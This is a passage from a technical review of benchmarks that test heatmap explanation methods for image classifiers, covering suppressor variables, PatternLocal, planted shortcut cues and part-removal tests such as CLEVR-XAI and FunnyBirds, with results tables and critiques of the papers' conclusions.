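At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, the activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to a perfect 1. (PatternNet estimates an activation pattern for each unit and passes these patterns back through the network in place of the weights.) SHAP and LRP did moderately well. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle one pixel's values between images and measure how much accuracy drops. LRP and the shuffling methods gave much higher values to the upper right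 corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only signal.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the best-scoring methods, had an advantage because the signal is in the same place in every image. Their maps for one image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. The researchers suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. Such a method can score well when every image has the same correct answer, but it would be of little use for finding a mole that can appear anywhere.

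### Tetrominoes on three backgrounds

The later benchmark by Clark and colleagues, XAI-TRIS, includes shapes that move. It has four problems, all with two classes:

- a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background;
- the same two shapes, but multiplied into the background so that they change its contrast;
- a thinner T or L at a random position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees;
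- both shapes in every image, each either added or subtracted, where the class depends on whether the two signs match.

Each problem comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel is independent; the same noise blurred, so that neighbouring pixels have similar values; and grey-scale ImageNet photographs. Blurring creates the suppressors because a pixel beside the shape then shares most of its noise with the pixels under the shape, and a model can subtract one from the other to cancel the shared noise.

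There are 40,000 images for each of the twelve combinations. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on all of them, and a logistic regression on the first problem, which is the only one a linear model can solve. They set the strength of the shapes, α, so that the average accuracy reached at least 80%. The convolutional network came out as follows:

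| Problem | White noise | Blurred noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shapes, added | α = 0.03, 90.1% | α = 0.02, 99.9% | α = 0.1, 93.9% |
| Fixed shapes, multiplied | α = 0.64, 100% | α = 0.04, 98.5% | α = 0.3, 91.3% |
| Moved and turned shapes | α = 0.575, 100% | α = 0.375, 100% | α = 0.6, 99.9% |
| Matching signs | α = 0.1, 100% | α = 0.1, 100% | α = 0.2, 100% |

The first row is good evidence that the networks use the suppressors. The shapes are fainter on the blurred background, but accuracy is higher, rising from 89.7% to 100% for the logistic regression. The model probably uses the pixels around the shape to cancel the noise under it, which it can't do when each pixel's noise is independent.

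Clark and colleagues report the explanation scores as plots rather than tables. In most combinations, the sixteen explanation methods did worse on blurred noise than on white noise. The drop was clearest for the moved and turned shapes, where a smaller share of each map's total value fell on the shape. Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors, but those shapes were also fainter in the blurred noise, where α was 0.375 instead of 0.575.

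Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) later separated the two causes in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They kept α at 0.2 in the problem with matching signs and gradually replaced the white noise with blurred noise. The scores of every method except their new one fell as the share of blurred noise grew.

The comparison between explanation methods and maps that ignore the network is more mixed than the summary of XAI-TRIS suggests. The Laplace edge filter, which also did very well on blurred backgrounds, had the best score for the fully connected network on the moved and turned shapes, and nearly the best for the convolutional one. The two edge filters, the random map and the image itself scored about the same in most combinations. Most explanation methods beat these four baselines on rank accuracy in most combinations, but the baselines matched or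 beat some methods on the other two scores, earth mover's distance and mass accuracy, in some combinations.

No method performed best in every test. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed partly to handle suppressors, did well on fixed shapes added to the background and best on matching signs, where both shapes always appear in the same places. They did worse when the shapes moved, as expected of maps that mostly reproduce an average.

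### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of the activation pattern without that weakness. Their method, PatternLocal, computes a separate pattern for each image from training images that resemble it:

1. Describe the image by a smaller set of features, for example the brightness of superpixels (small patches of similar pixels). The pixels themselves can also serve.
2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near this image, as LIME does. Call its weights w.
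3. Describe the training images by the same features, and give each one a weight that falls with its distance from the image being explained.
4. Run the linear model on the training images, which gives an output ỹ for each.
5. Give each feature the value

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 3, and λ keeps the result stable when few training images are close. The method uses ỹ and not the true label, because the label would explain the task instead of the network.

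The paper illustrates this with three inputs. Two signals s₁ and s₂ and a distractor d are independent, and

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The class is the sign of s₁·s₂. An ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the distractor. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the derivatives of this product are (1, 2, 1), so a gradient map gives the distractor x₃ half the value it gives x₂. Using the covariances of the whole data set, PatternLocal gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ values in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.

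Gjølbye and colleagues present this zero as exact for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but their proof uses the covariances of the full data set, which change when only nearby points count. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d each have a standard deviation of 1, and step 3 uses Gaussian weights. If the Gaussian also has a standard deviation of 1, the distractor gets 0.18 times as much as x₂. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.32, and it approaches the gradient's 0.5 as the neighbourhood shrinks further. The user therefore has to trade off how local the explanation is against how well it removes suppressors.

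Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with six other explanation methods and the two edge filters on XAI-TRIS, mainly using fully connected networks with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal was clearly the best on matching signs and on moved and turned shapes, except when those shapes were on blurred noise, where it did no better than the edge filters and sometimes worse.

Suppressors probably explain only part of the advantage. In the example pictures, Gjølbye and colleagues found the improvement clearest on white noise, where the background contains no suppressors. Averaging over similar training images also removes ordinary speckle and, for fixed shapes, fills in the outline from other images.

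The second test used real MRI slices of the brain, each 128 by 128 pixels. A program inserted three to five artificial lesions into each slice, either compact or irregular, and a convolutional network had to tell which kind they were. The table shows errors, so lower values are better. Distance error is one minus the earth mover's score, and mass error is one minus mass accuracy.

| Method | Distance error, all values | Mass error, all values | Distance error, values above 0.9 | Mass error, values above 0.9 |
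|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient map | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
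| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

When all heatmap values are scored, PatternLocal beats only LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to keep only values above 0.9, since users look at the brightest patches. PatternLocal then has the lowest distance error, but five methods still have a lower mass error. Those five methods' results vary much more from slice to slice (Integrated Gradients has a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.06 for PatternLocal), so PatternLocal is the steadier choice. Even with the 0.9 cutoff, though, 83% of its value lies outside the lesions. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks doesn't fit this table.

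The tuning also favoured PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to minimise the distance between its heatmaps and the true masks of the validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one, and the gradient map, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation had none. Each search ran 200 trials and took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores. Someone with real scans has no true masks, so they would have to choose the settings another way.

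PatternLocal also needs access to the training data when it explains an image, which privacy rules may forbid, and it needs enough training images similar to that one. The images must be aligned so that a feature means the same thing in each. This assumption is reasonable for brain scans taken from a standard angle, but much less so for holiday photographs. The MRI version also can't mark anything smaller than a superpixel, which limits its use for fine detail.

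### Should a suppressor count as important?

The two-input analysis, both benchmarks and PatternLocal, all co-authored by Haufe, rely on the same definition, under which a method should mark an input only if that input is statistically associated with the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call this the statistical association property and defend it at length in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a position paper revised in April 2026.

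The argument starts with how people use heatmaps. A radiologist who sees a mark on tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss a sound model. A scientist may mistake a marked brain region for a correlate of the disease when it only helps the model cancel noise. An auditor may find that a hiring model gives weight to sex and conclude that it discriminates, although the model may be correcting for a difference between the sexes that is unrelated to job performance. In all three cases, someone who knows only that the model uses an input is likely to draw the wrong conclusion.

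The opposing view, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues share, is that a heatmap should describe the network. Sundararajan and colleagues turn this view into an axiom: if an image and the reference differ in one input and get different outputs, the heatmap must give that input a non-zero value. No method can satisfy both this axiom and the statistical association property. In the two-input model, if x₁ stays at 0.2 and x₂ changes from 0 to −1, the score rises from 0.2 to 1. The axiom therefore requires a non-zero value for x₂, while the statistical association property requires zero.

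Some of the disagreement is about what it means to change an input. Suppose x₁ = y − x₂, so that the best model adds the two inputs and recovers y. If x₂ is the light in the room and someone turns on a lamp, x₁ falls by as much as x₂ rises, so the score stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use this example to question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all. But if a tester edits x₂ in the stored image, x₁ stays as it was and the score changes. Deletion tests and most heatmap methods change inputs in this second way.

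It is useful for a heatmap to show suppressors because a model that cancels noise depends on the noise staying correlated. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the correlation in the first example drops from 0.8 to 0. The weights (1, −0.8) now add noise instead of removing it, and accuracy falls from 95% to 78%, which is worse than the 84% that x₁ achieves alone. A gradient map hints at this weakness by giving x₂ a nonzero value, whereas an activation pattern computed on the old data gives x₂ a zero.

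Haufe and colleagues also state the definition for single inputs, but inputs can be informative together without being informative alone. In the problem with matching signs, each shape is added as often as it is subtracted in both classes, so no single pixel of either shape is associated with the class. Taken literally, the definition would leave the mask empty. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting pixels that are associated with the class "by construction". A looser rule, accepting any input that is informative in combination with others, would include the suppressors again, because x₂ is informative once x₁ is known. Telling suppressors apart from the pixels of these shapes requires knowledge of how the data arose, which the builder of a benchmark has but the owner of a real data set usually doesn't.

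Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve the developer, the doctor and the regulator at once. But they reject using a map made for the developer to answer the doctor's or the regulator's questions. That seems right, and a map that leaves out suppressors is likewise the wrong one for finding out what could break a network.

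A reader mainly needs to know which kind of heatmap they have, because gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and SHAP can all mark suppressors. If one of these marks the skin next to a mole, the skin may differ between the classes, or the network may be using it to correct for skin tone or lighting. Training a small classifier on that patch alone can help distinguish these cases. If it does better than chance on new images, the patch carries class information by itself. If it doesn't, the patch may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with something else in the picture.

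The same ambiguity affects benchmark scores. A low score on a blurred background means the map is a poor guide to where the class information is, but the network may still have used the background pixels that the benchmark counts as false positives.

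## Can a heatmap show which cue the model relied on?

A mask built from the data can't prove which pixels a network used. A tester can remove much of the doubt by planting a cue and checking that the network's output depends on it before looking at the heatmap. Most of these tests involve shortcuts, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray.

A developer who suspects that the network uses the tag can confirm it only if the heatmap marks the tag when the network uses it and leaves it blank otherwise. For a developer who suspects nothing to discover the tag, the mark must also be noticeable to someone who doesn't know where to look. An auditor can rule out shortcuts only if unmarked regions have no influence on the prediction.

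### When a single cue decides

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene to make BAM, a benchmark of 100,000 images in which every object appears equally often in every scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%, while the object network's rose from 91.1% to 93.1%. A dog in the picture should therefore be much brighter in the object network's heatmap than in the scene network's.

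For a finer comparison, the researchers trained ten scene networks, the first with dogs in one scene class, the second with dogs in two, and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 19 points. When every class contained dogs, it lowered accuracy by 2 points. Grad-CAM's values on the dog closely tracked the size of this accuracy loss. The other methods' heatmaps changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation outlined the dog every time.

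The comparison between the object and scene networks favours maps that fill the whole object, because it scales each map to run from 0 to 1 and then averages the values over the object. A map that marks only 2% of the dog's pixels can't average more than 0.02 there. But Grad-CAM also had the highest correlation of any heatmap method with the drop in accuracy, and a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the values.

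Yang and Kim also made dog-like patches that barely change a network's output. In over 80% of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient map gave these patches much higher values than the scene they covered. Some of those high values may be correct, because Yang and Kim kept only positive values. If parts of a patch add 5 to the score and other parts subtract 5, a correct map of contributions has bright pixels there even though the total is zero. Their conclusion that Grad-CAM and the gradient map are the least likely to give false positives is therefore better supported for Grad-CAM, which also did well in the other tests. None of the tests measured whether the methods missed cues that the network used.

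In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) keep each image's label with an adjustable probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the resulting label. A network that doesn't use the cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5.

The experiment used photographs of similar bird species and five kinds of planted change: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained with r = 0.5, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so those 70 must have relied on the planted change. Nearly all of a heatmap's absolute value should then fall inside the changed region. SHAP came closest of the five methods tested, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%. The gradient map, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse.

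Some of the missing 31% could be legitimate, because a network may detect that a region is unusually bright by comparing it with its surroundings, which then act as suppressors. This explanation is weaker for a watermark, which the network can recognise by its shape.

The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although the absence was just as informative. Because LIME works by hiding parts of an image, it can't test the effect of adding a missing watermark. A map for the class without the watermark can therefore mislead people about the reason for the prediction.

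When r is above 0.5, the bird itself predicts the label some of the time, so it should share the credit with the cue. Zhou and colleagues calculate how the Shapley value would divide the network's accuracy between the cue and the rest of the image. For a nearly perfect network, the cue's share should be at least 1.5 − r, or 70% if r = 0.8. The share SHAP gave the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, and the gradient map stayed in the right range for images with the watermark. For the other kinds of change, even SHAP didn't show this decline.

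### When several cues decide

A real network may combine cues, for example by using a glove to recognise a baseball bat only when a player is also in the picture. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to test this. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Seven labelling rules range from "1 if the large box is present" to

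- with a large box: 1 if the small box is also present, otherwise 0;
- without a large box: 1 for the letter B, 0 for A.

Each rule has up to twelve groups of images, one for each combination of objects. The networks classified new images from every group almost perfectly. Comparing groups that differ in one object shows whether that object changes the output. A heatmap's score is its mass accuracy on the objects that matter, and a method succeeds if the score exceeds 0.5.

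On the two rules that involve a single object, most of the ten methods passed on average. Only DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule passed in every group for both rules. The gradient map, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation failed. The black background probably hurt the gradient map, which, unlike input×gradient, can mark black pixels.

Every method scored lower on the five rules with several cues. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged just above 0.5, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. Only a variant of LRP passed in every group, and only for the rule "1 if both boxes are present". Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a reader couldn't work out the rule from the maps.

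Some of the difficulty comes from asking a heatmap to show that something is missing. If a network outputs 0 because there is a large box but no small one, the small box could have been anywhere, so no set of pixels can show its absence. The mask marks only the large box. But scores also fell on the easy rules when the image contained an irrelevant object, even though the reason for the output stayed the same. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, all methods scored far below 0.5 in the worst groups, even for the rules with one cue.

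### Marks where a cue could have been

Heatmaps may also mark an irrelevant region because the cue appears there in other images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, call this feature leakage. Their BlockMNIST images have two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds the same square pattern in every image. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, yet the gradient maps marked both blocks.

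As a check, the researchers trained networks on images that always had the digit at the top. Their gradient maps marked only the top block. The networks' accuracy fell from 100% to about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom, which confirmed that they had learned to ignore that area.

A small example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an image has five positions. One of them holds 1 for class A or −1 for class B, and the others hold 0. Both of these networks classify every such image correctly:

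Sum network: S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Threshold network: S = 2·Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)]

| | Sum network | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Score for (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient there | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Score if every input falls by 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.3 |

The sum network's gradient correctly shows that a signal in any position would change the score, but it doesn't show where the signal is in this image. Shah and colleagues prove that, on data like this, a very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes with the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients at every position where the signal could occur.

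Adversarial training uses images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause errors. The last row of the table suggests why it helps. Small changes at all five positions add up in the sum network and flip its answer, while the threshold network ignores small values at empty positions. Training that penalises such flips therefore favours networks like the threshold network. In the experiments, the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues also prove that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer, but they leave the explanation for larger networks open.

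Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and covering parts of the image all leaked too. Input×gradient would avoid the problem in the five-position example because the empty positions are zero, but BlockMNIST's square pattern is nonzero. Adversarial training also stopped the leakage in these methods, except for LRP on a ResNet18. LRP on ordinary ResNet18 networks marked the pattern even when the digit was always at the top, so leakage can't be its only problem.

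Some of the heatmap's marks on the pattern might correctly show its effect on the score. The researchers checked that the predicted class stayed the same without the pattern, but the score can change a good deal without changing the prediction.

In SMERF, adversarial training improved the gradient map and SmoothGrad on the simple rules, but all methods still did worse on the complex rules, which involve several cues.

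### Confirming a suspected shortcut

A heatmap that marks a hospital tag is good evidence of reliance on the tag only if it would not mark the tag for a network that ignores it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared heatmaps from networks that rely on such a cue with heatmaps from networks that don't. They planted a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, they counted the network as relying on it. If fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue and class they tested, they counted the network as normal.

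They then measured how closely each heatmap of a tagged image resembled a map that marks only the tag, using the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical:

| Method | Hands, uses tag | Hands, ignores tag | Knees, uses tag | Knees, ignores tag | Dogs, uses tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
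| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation has the highest scores both for networks that use the tag and for networks that ignore it, so a high score doesn't show that a network relied on the tag. For the dogs, the gradient map appeared to detect the tag better when the network ignored it. All four methods also did poorly on the blurred background, even though the testers knew it was there.

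*Feature salience* (February 2026) found a similar problem using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles with altered lightness. Lightness was confounded with class in one training set and balanced in another. Every explanation method except Deconvnet seemed to assign importance mainly by pixel intensity. A bright mark on a heatmap can therefore reflect how conspicuous a feature is, whether or not the network learned to use it.

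Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a cue to explain images that contain it, and to explain the score of the class that the cue should favour. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a network that must use a similar cue and checking whether the planned heatmap method finds it. The table shows that this test should also include a network that ignores the cue.

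A developer who suspects that the model relies on the tag can test this more directly by adding the tag to clean images and counting how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their networks. This measures reliance without a heatmap, but a heatmap can still help the developer choose which part of the tag to test next.

### Discovering a shortcut nobody suspects

The main reason to use a heatmap is to find cues no one suspected, because the direct test only works for a cue someone already suspects. Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of shortcut and normal networks on clean images. For the tag in hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation, so its maps gave little sign of the shortcut. The maps from the other three methods differed more, with similarities of only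 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. The similarity scores alone can't establish this, because we would also need to know whether the maps of two normal networks differ as much.

Their study of 200 people is better evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and the researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The median ratings for the classifier with a shortcut were:

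| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 3 | 2 |

The SmoothGrad maps made people more doubtful, but moved them only to the middle of the scale. Only participants who saw TCAV results and received a warning rejected the classifier. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can't test for a cue that nobody has thought of.

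A cue that always appears in the same place is easier to discover. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. On images with the square, the brightest point fell there 96% of the time for the gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without it, the figures were still 56% and 92%. The network seems to respond to the corner even when it is empty, so a user could notice the highlighted corner without having any images that contain the square. Highlighting a place where the cue could have been was misleading in BlockMNIST, but here it reveals the shortcut.

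When Zhou and colleagues made their planted changes fainter or stronger, only SHAP's performance on watermarks showed a clear trend, improving as the watermarks became more visible. But people need the most help with faint cues, which they are likely to overlook in the images themselves.

Looking at many heatmaps together may help more than inspecting them one by one. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups heatmaps by recurring spatial patterns, then alters the marked regions to see whether the model's performance changes. The second step matters because a recurring mark could also come from leakage or from a conspicuous but irrelevant object. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) starts from a mistake and maps which pixels in the training images contributed to it. In its planted test, a patch makes the network mistake ships for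 dogs, and the map should highlight that patch in the training images. This approach needs a test image that the model gets wrong because of the shortcut.

### Ruling shortcuts out

None of these tests supports using a clean-looking heatmap as proof that a network has no shortcut. Heatmaps often miss cues, especially blur and the absence of a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) also shows that, with methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients, a feature can get a value of zero even when the output is sensitive to it. (Linear means that the map for a sum of two networks is the sum of their maps.)

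Integrated Gradients can give zero to a pixel that affects the model's score. For example, a model might compute the score S = 4x(1 − x), where x is the pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives a white pixel zero because the score is 0 for both black and white. But changing the pixel to mid-grey raises the score to 1.

The share of a heatmap that falls on the background is no more reliable as a measure of overfitting. In SMERF, adding an irrelevant object changed where the heatmap's values fell, even though the labelling rule stayed the same. Masking tests more directly whether a model relies on the background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) applies it to radar images of military and other vehicles. On MSTAR, an older collection, accuracy was still 73.3%, about seven times chance, with the vehicle blanked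 out and only a narrow frame of background left.

That figure shows that the background contains class information, but not how much a network relies on it when the vehicle is also visible. In another collection, ATRNet-STAR, accuracy from the background alone was 75.6% on scenes from the training data and 6.9% on new scenes. Removing the background from the new scenes raised accuracy by 8 points, to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network.

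An auditor can rule out a particular cue to a useful degree by adding and removing it in many images and finding that the model's scores hardly change. It is impossible to do this for every cue, but testing on data from new hospitals or scenes can expose a shortcut nobody has identified, provided the shortcut no longer predicts the label there.

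## Do the tests agree on which method is best, and do their rankings hold for newer networks?

The tests described so far don't agree about every method. In BAM, Grad-CAM tracked planted objects better than any other heatmap method, but in the grid tests it marked photographs that could not have affected the score. Broader benchmarks, which compare many methods on images with a known answer, also disagree about Grad-CAM, which came last in one and first on one of the networks in another.

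### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues' benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 computer-rendered scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects that often partly hide one another. The network receives a scene and a question about it. The 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", each concern a single object, whose pixels form the mask. The 100,000 complex questions also involve comparison, counting and position. A map that marks every object regardless of the question scores badly.

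The 12-layer Relation Network answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. The table gives average scores for correct answers. The complex column leaves out counting questions and uses the strictest mask, which contains only the objects the question singles out. The last column gives the share of each map's total value that falls on any object.

| Method | Simple, mass accuracy | Simple, rank accuracy | Complex, mass accuracy | Simple, mass on any object |
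|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best combination of rules | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| LRP z+ in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Gradient map | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
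| Input×gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

(VarGrad is SmoothGrad with the variance of the noisy gradients in place of their mean.)

These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues chose not only the colour pooling but also the variant of each method that scored highest on the simple questions. They then kept the same choices for the complex questions, which use the same images. Some of the choices made a large difference:

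- Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with the usual black reference, which would put it ninth of eleven. The scores in the table come from a reference with the average colour of the training images.
- SmoothGrad needed 300 samples and a noise level of 0.05. With the settings its inventors recommend, it lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy.
- LRP did best with the z+ rule in every hidden layer and a special rule for the pixels. With the epsilon rule in every layer, it did very poorly.

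Samek also helped invent LRP, which offered many combinations of rules to try. But tuning the rules can't explain LRP's whole lead, because LRP with the plain z+ rule in every layer came second.

The grey reference gives Integrated Gradients a further advantage because the background of the scenes is also grey, so the method assigns it almost no value whatever the network does. This probably explains much of the 0.97 in the last column. Of the value that falls on objects, roughly 73% (0.71/0.97) lies on the right object for Integrated Gradients, compared with 74% for the gradient map and 89% for LRP. Integrated Gradients therefore seems to beat the gradient map because it leaves the background blank, not because it separates the right object from the others any better.

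Guided Backpropagation and z+ scored well here, although in other tests their maps barely depended on the class or the upper layers. Arras and colleagues suspect that those other tests are too far removed from the original network and task, and that convergence may matter only in deeper networks. But both results can be right, because the question enters the network partway through and changes which units are active. A heatmap can therefore follow the question without depending on the answer it explains. If the question is about the colour of a yellow ball, for example, a method that gives the same map for "yellow" and "brown" can still get a perfect score by marking the ball. Arras and colleagues explained only the answer that the network gave, so their scores can't reveal this fault.

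### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) includes heatmaps for different classes in its test. Its program combines 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, and 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations serve as species. The paper used 50,000 images for training and 500 for testing. The test adds up a heatmap's values over each part, so a map has to be right about the parts but not about the pixels within them.

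Suppose a heatmap gives the beak 40% of its total, the wings 30%, the tail 20%, the feet 6% and the eyes 4%. With a threshold of 10%, the first three parts count as important. Hesse and colleagues then calculate three scores.

**Completeness** combines several checks. The prediction should stay the same if the program redraws the bird with only the three important parts, and change if the program removes them. The important parts should also be enough to identify the species. An explanation that marked everything would pass these checks, so half of the completeness score depends on leaving unimportant parts and background objects unmarked.

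**Correctness** compares the heatmap's ranking of the parts with the effect of removing each one. If removing the beak lowers the class score by 0.1, the wings by 0.5, the tail by 0.2, the feet by 0.05 and the eyes by 0, the rank correlation is 0.7 and correctness is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. A map unrelated to the network would average 0.5.

**Contrastivity** compares the maps for two other species that each share two parts with the bird. If one species shares the bird's beak and wings, the map for that species should give those parts more importance than the map for the other species does.

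Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method, including four networks designed to be easier to explain. The table shows the mean of the three scores for four general methods, with Integrated Gradients in two versions:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
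| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Input×gradient | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

LIME's mean was only about 0.3, but its completeness was similar to Integrated Gradients'. It probably got no credit for the other two scores, because here it only labelled regions as important or unimportant. Every method was weak on correctness. The maps often identified the important parts but didn't rank them reliably, which is discouraging for a user who wants to know which of two small features mattered more.

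### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended part removal to silhouettes, time series and tables. They turned the birds into white silhouettes on black, dropped three species that differed only in colour, and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on the rest. They made the time series by following each silhouette's outline and recording its distance from the centre. For the tables, they trained a small network on three numerical inputs.

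They tested nine methods, six of them on the silhouettes. Similarity treats the map and the known importances as two distributions and adds up the smaller value at each position, so a score of 1 means they are identical. The AUC here compares important pixels with randomly chosen ones, and chance level is again 0.5.

| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
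| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| Gradient map | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by switching groups of inputs off, and LORE fits a decision tree to artificial examples near the input. On the time series, RISE had the highest similarity (0.522), followed by LIME (0.442) and two versions of T-SHAP, a variant of SHAP for time series (0.424 and 0.386). KernelSHAP scored 0.007. The time-series classifier was much weaker than the silhouette classifier, with an F1 score of 0.63 compared with 0.89.

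The similarity scores for silhouettes hardly separate the methods. The scores of the top three methods have standard deviations of about 0.43, which is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38. Each of these methods must therefore have done very well on some images and very badly on many others.

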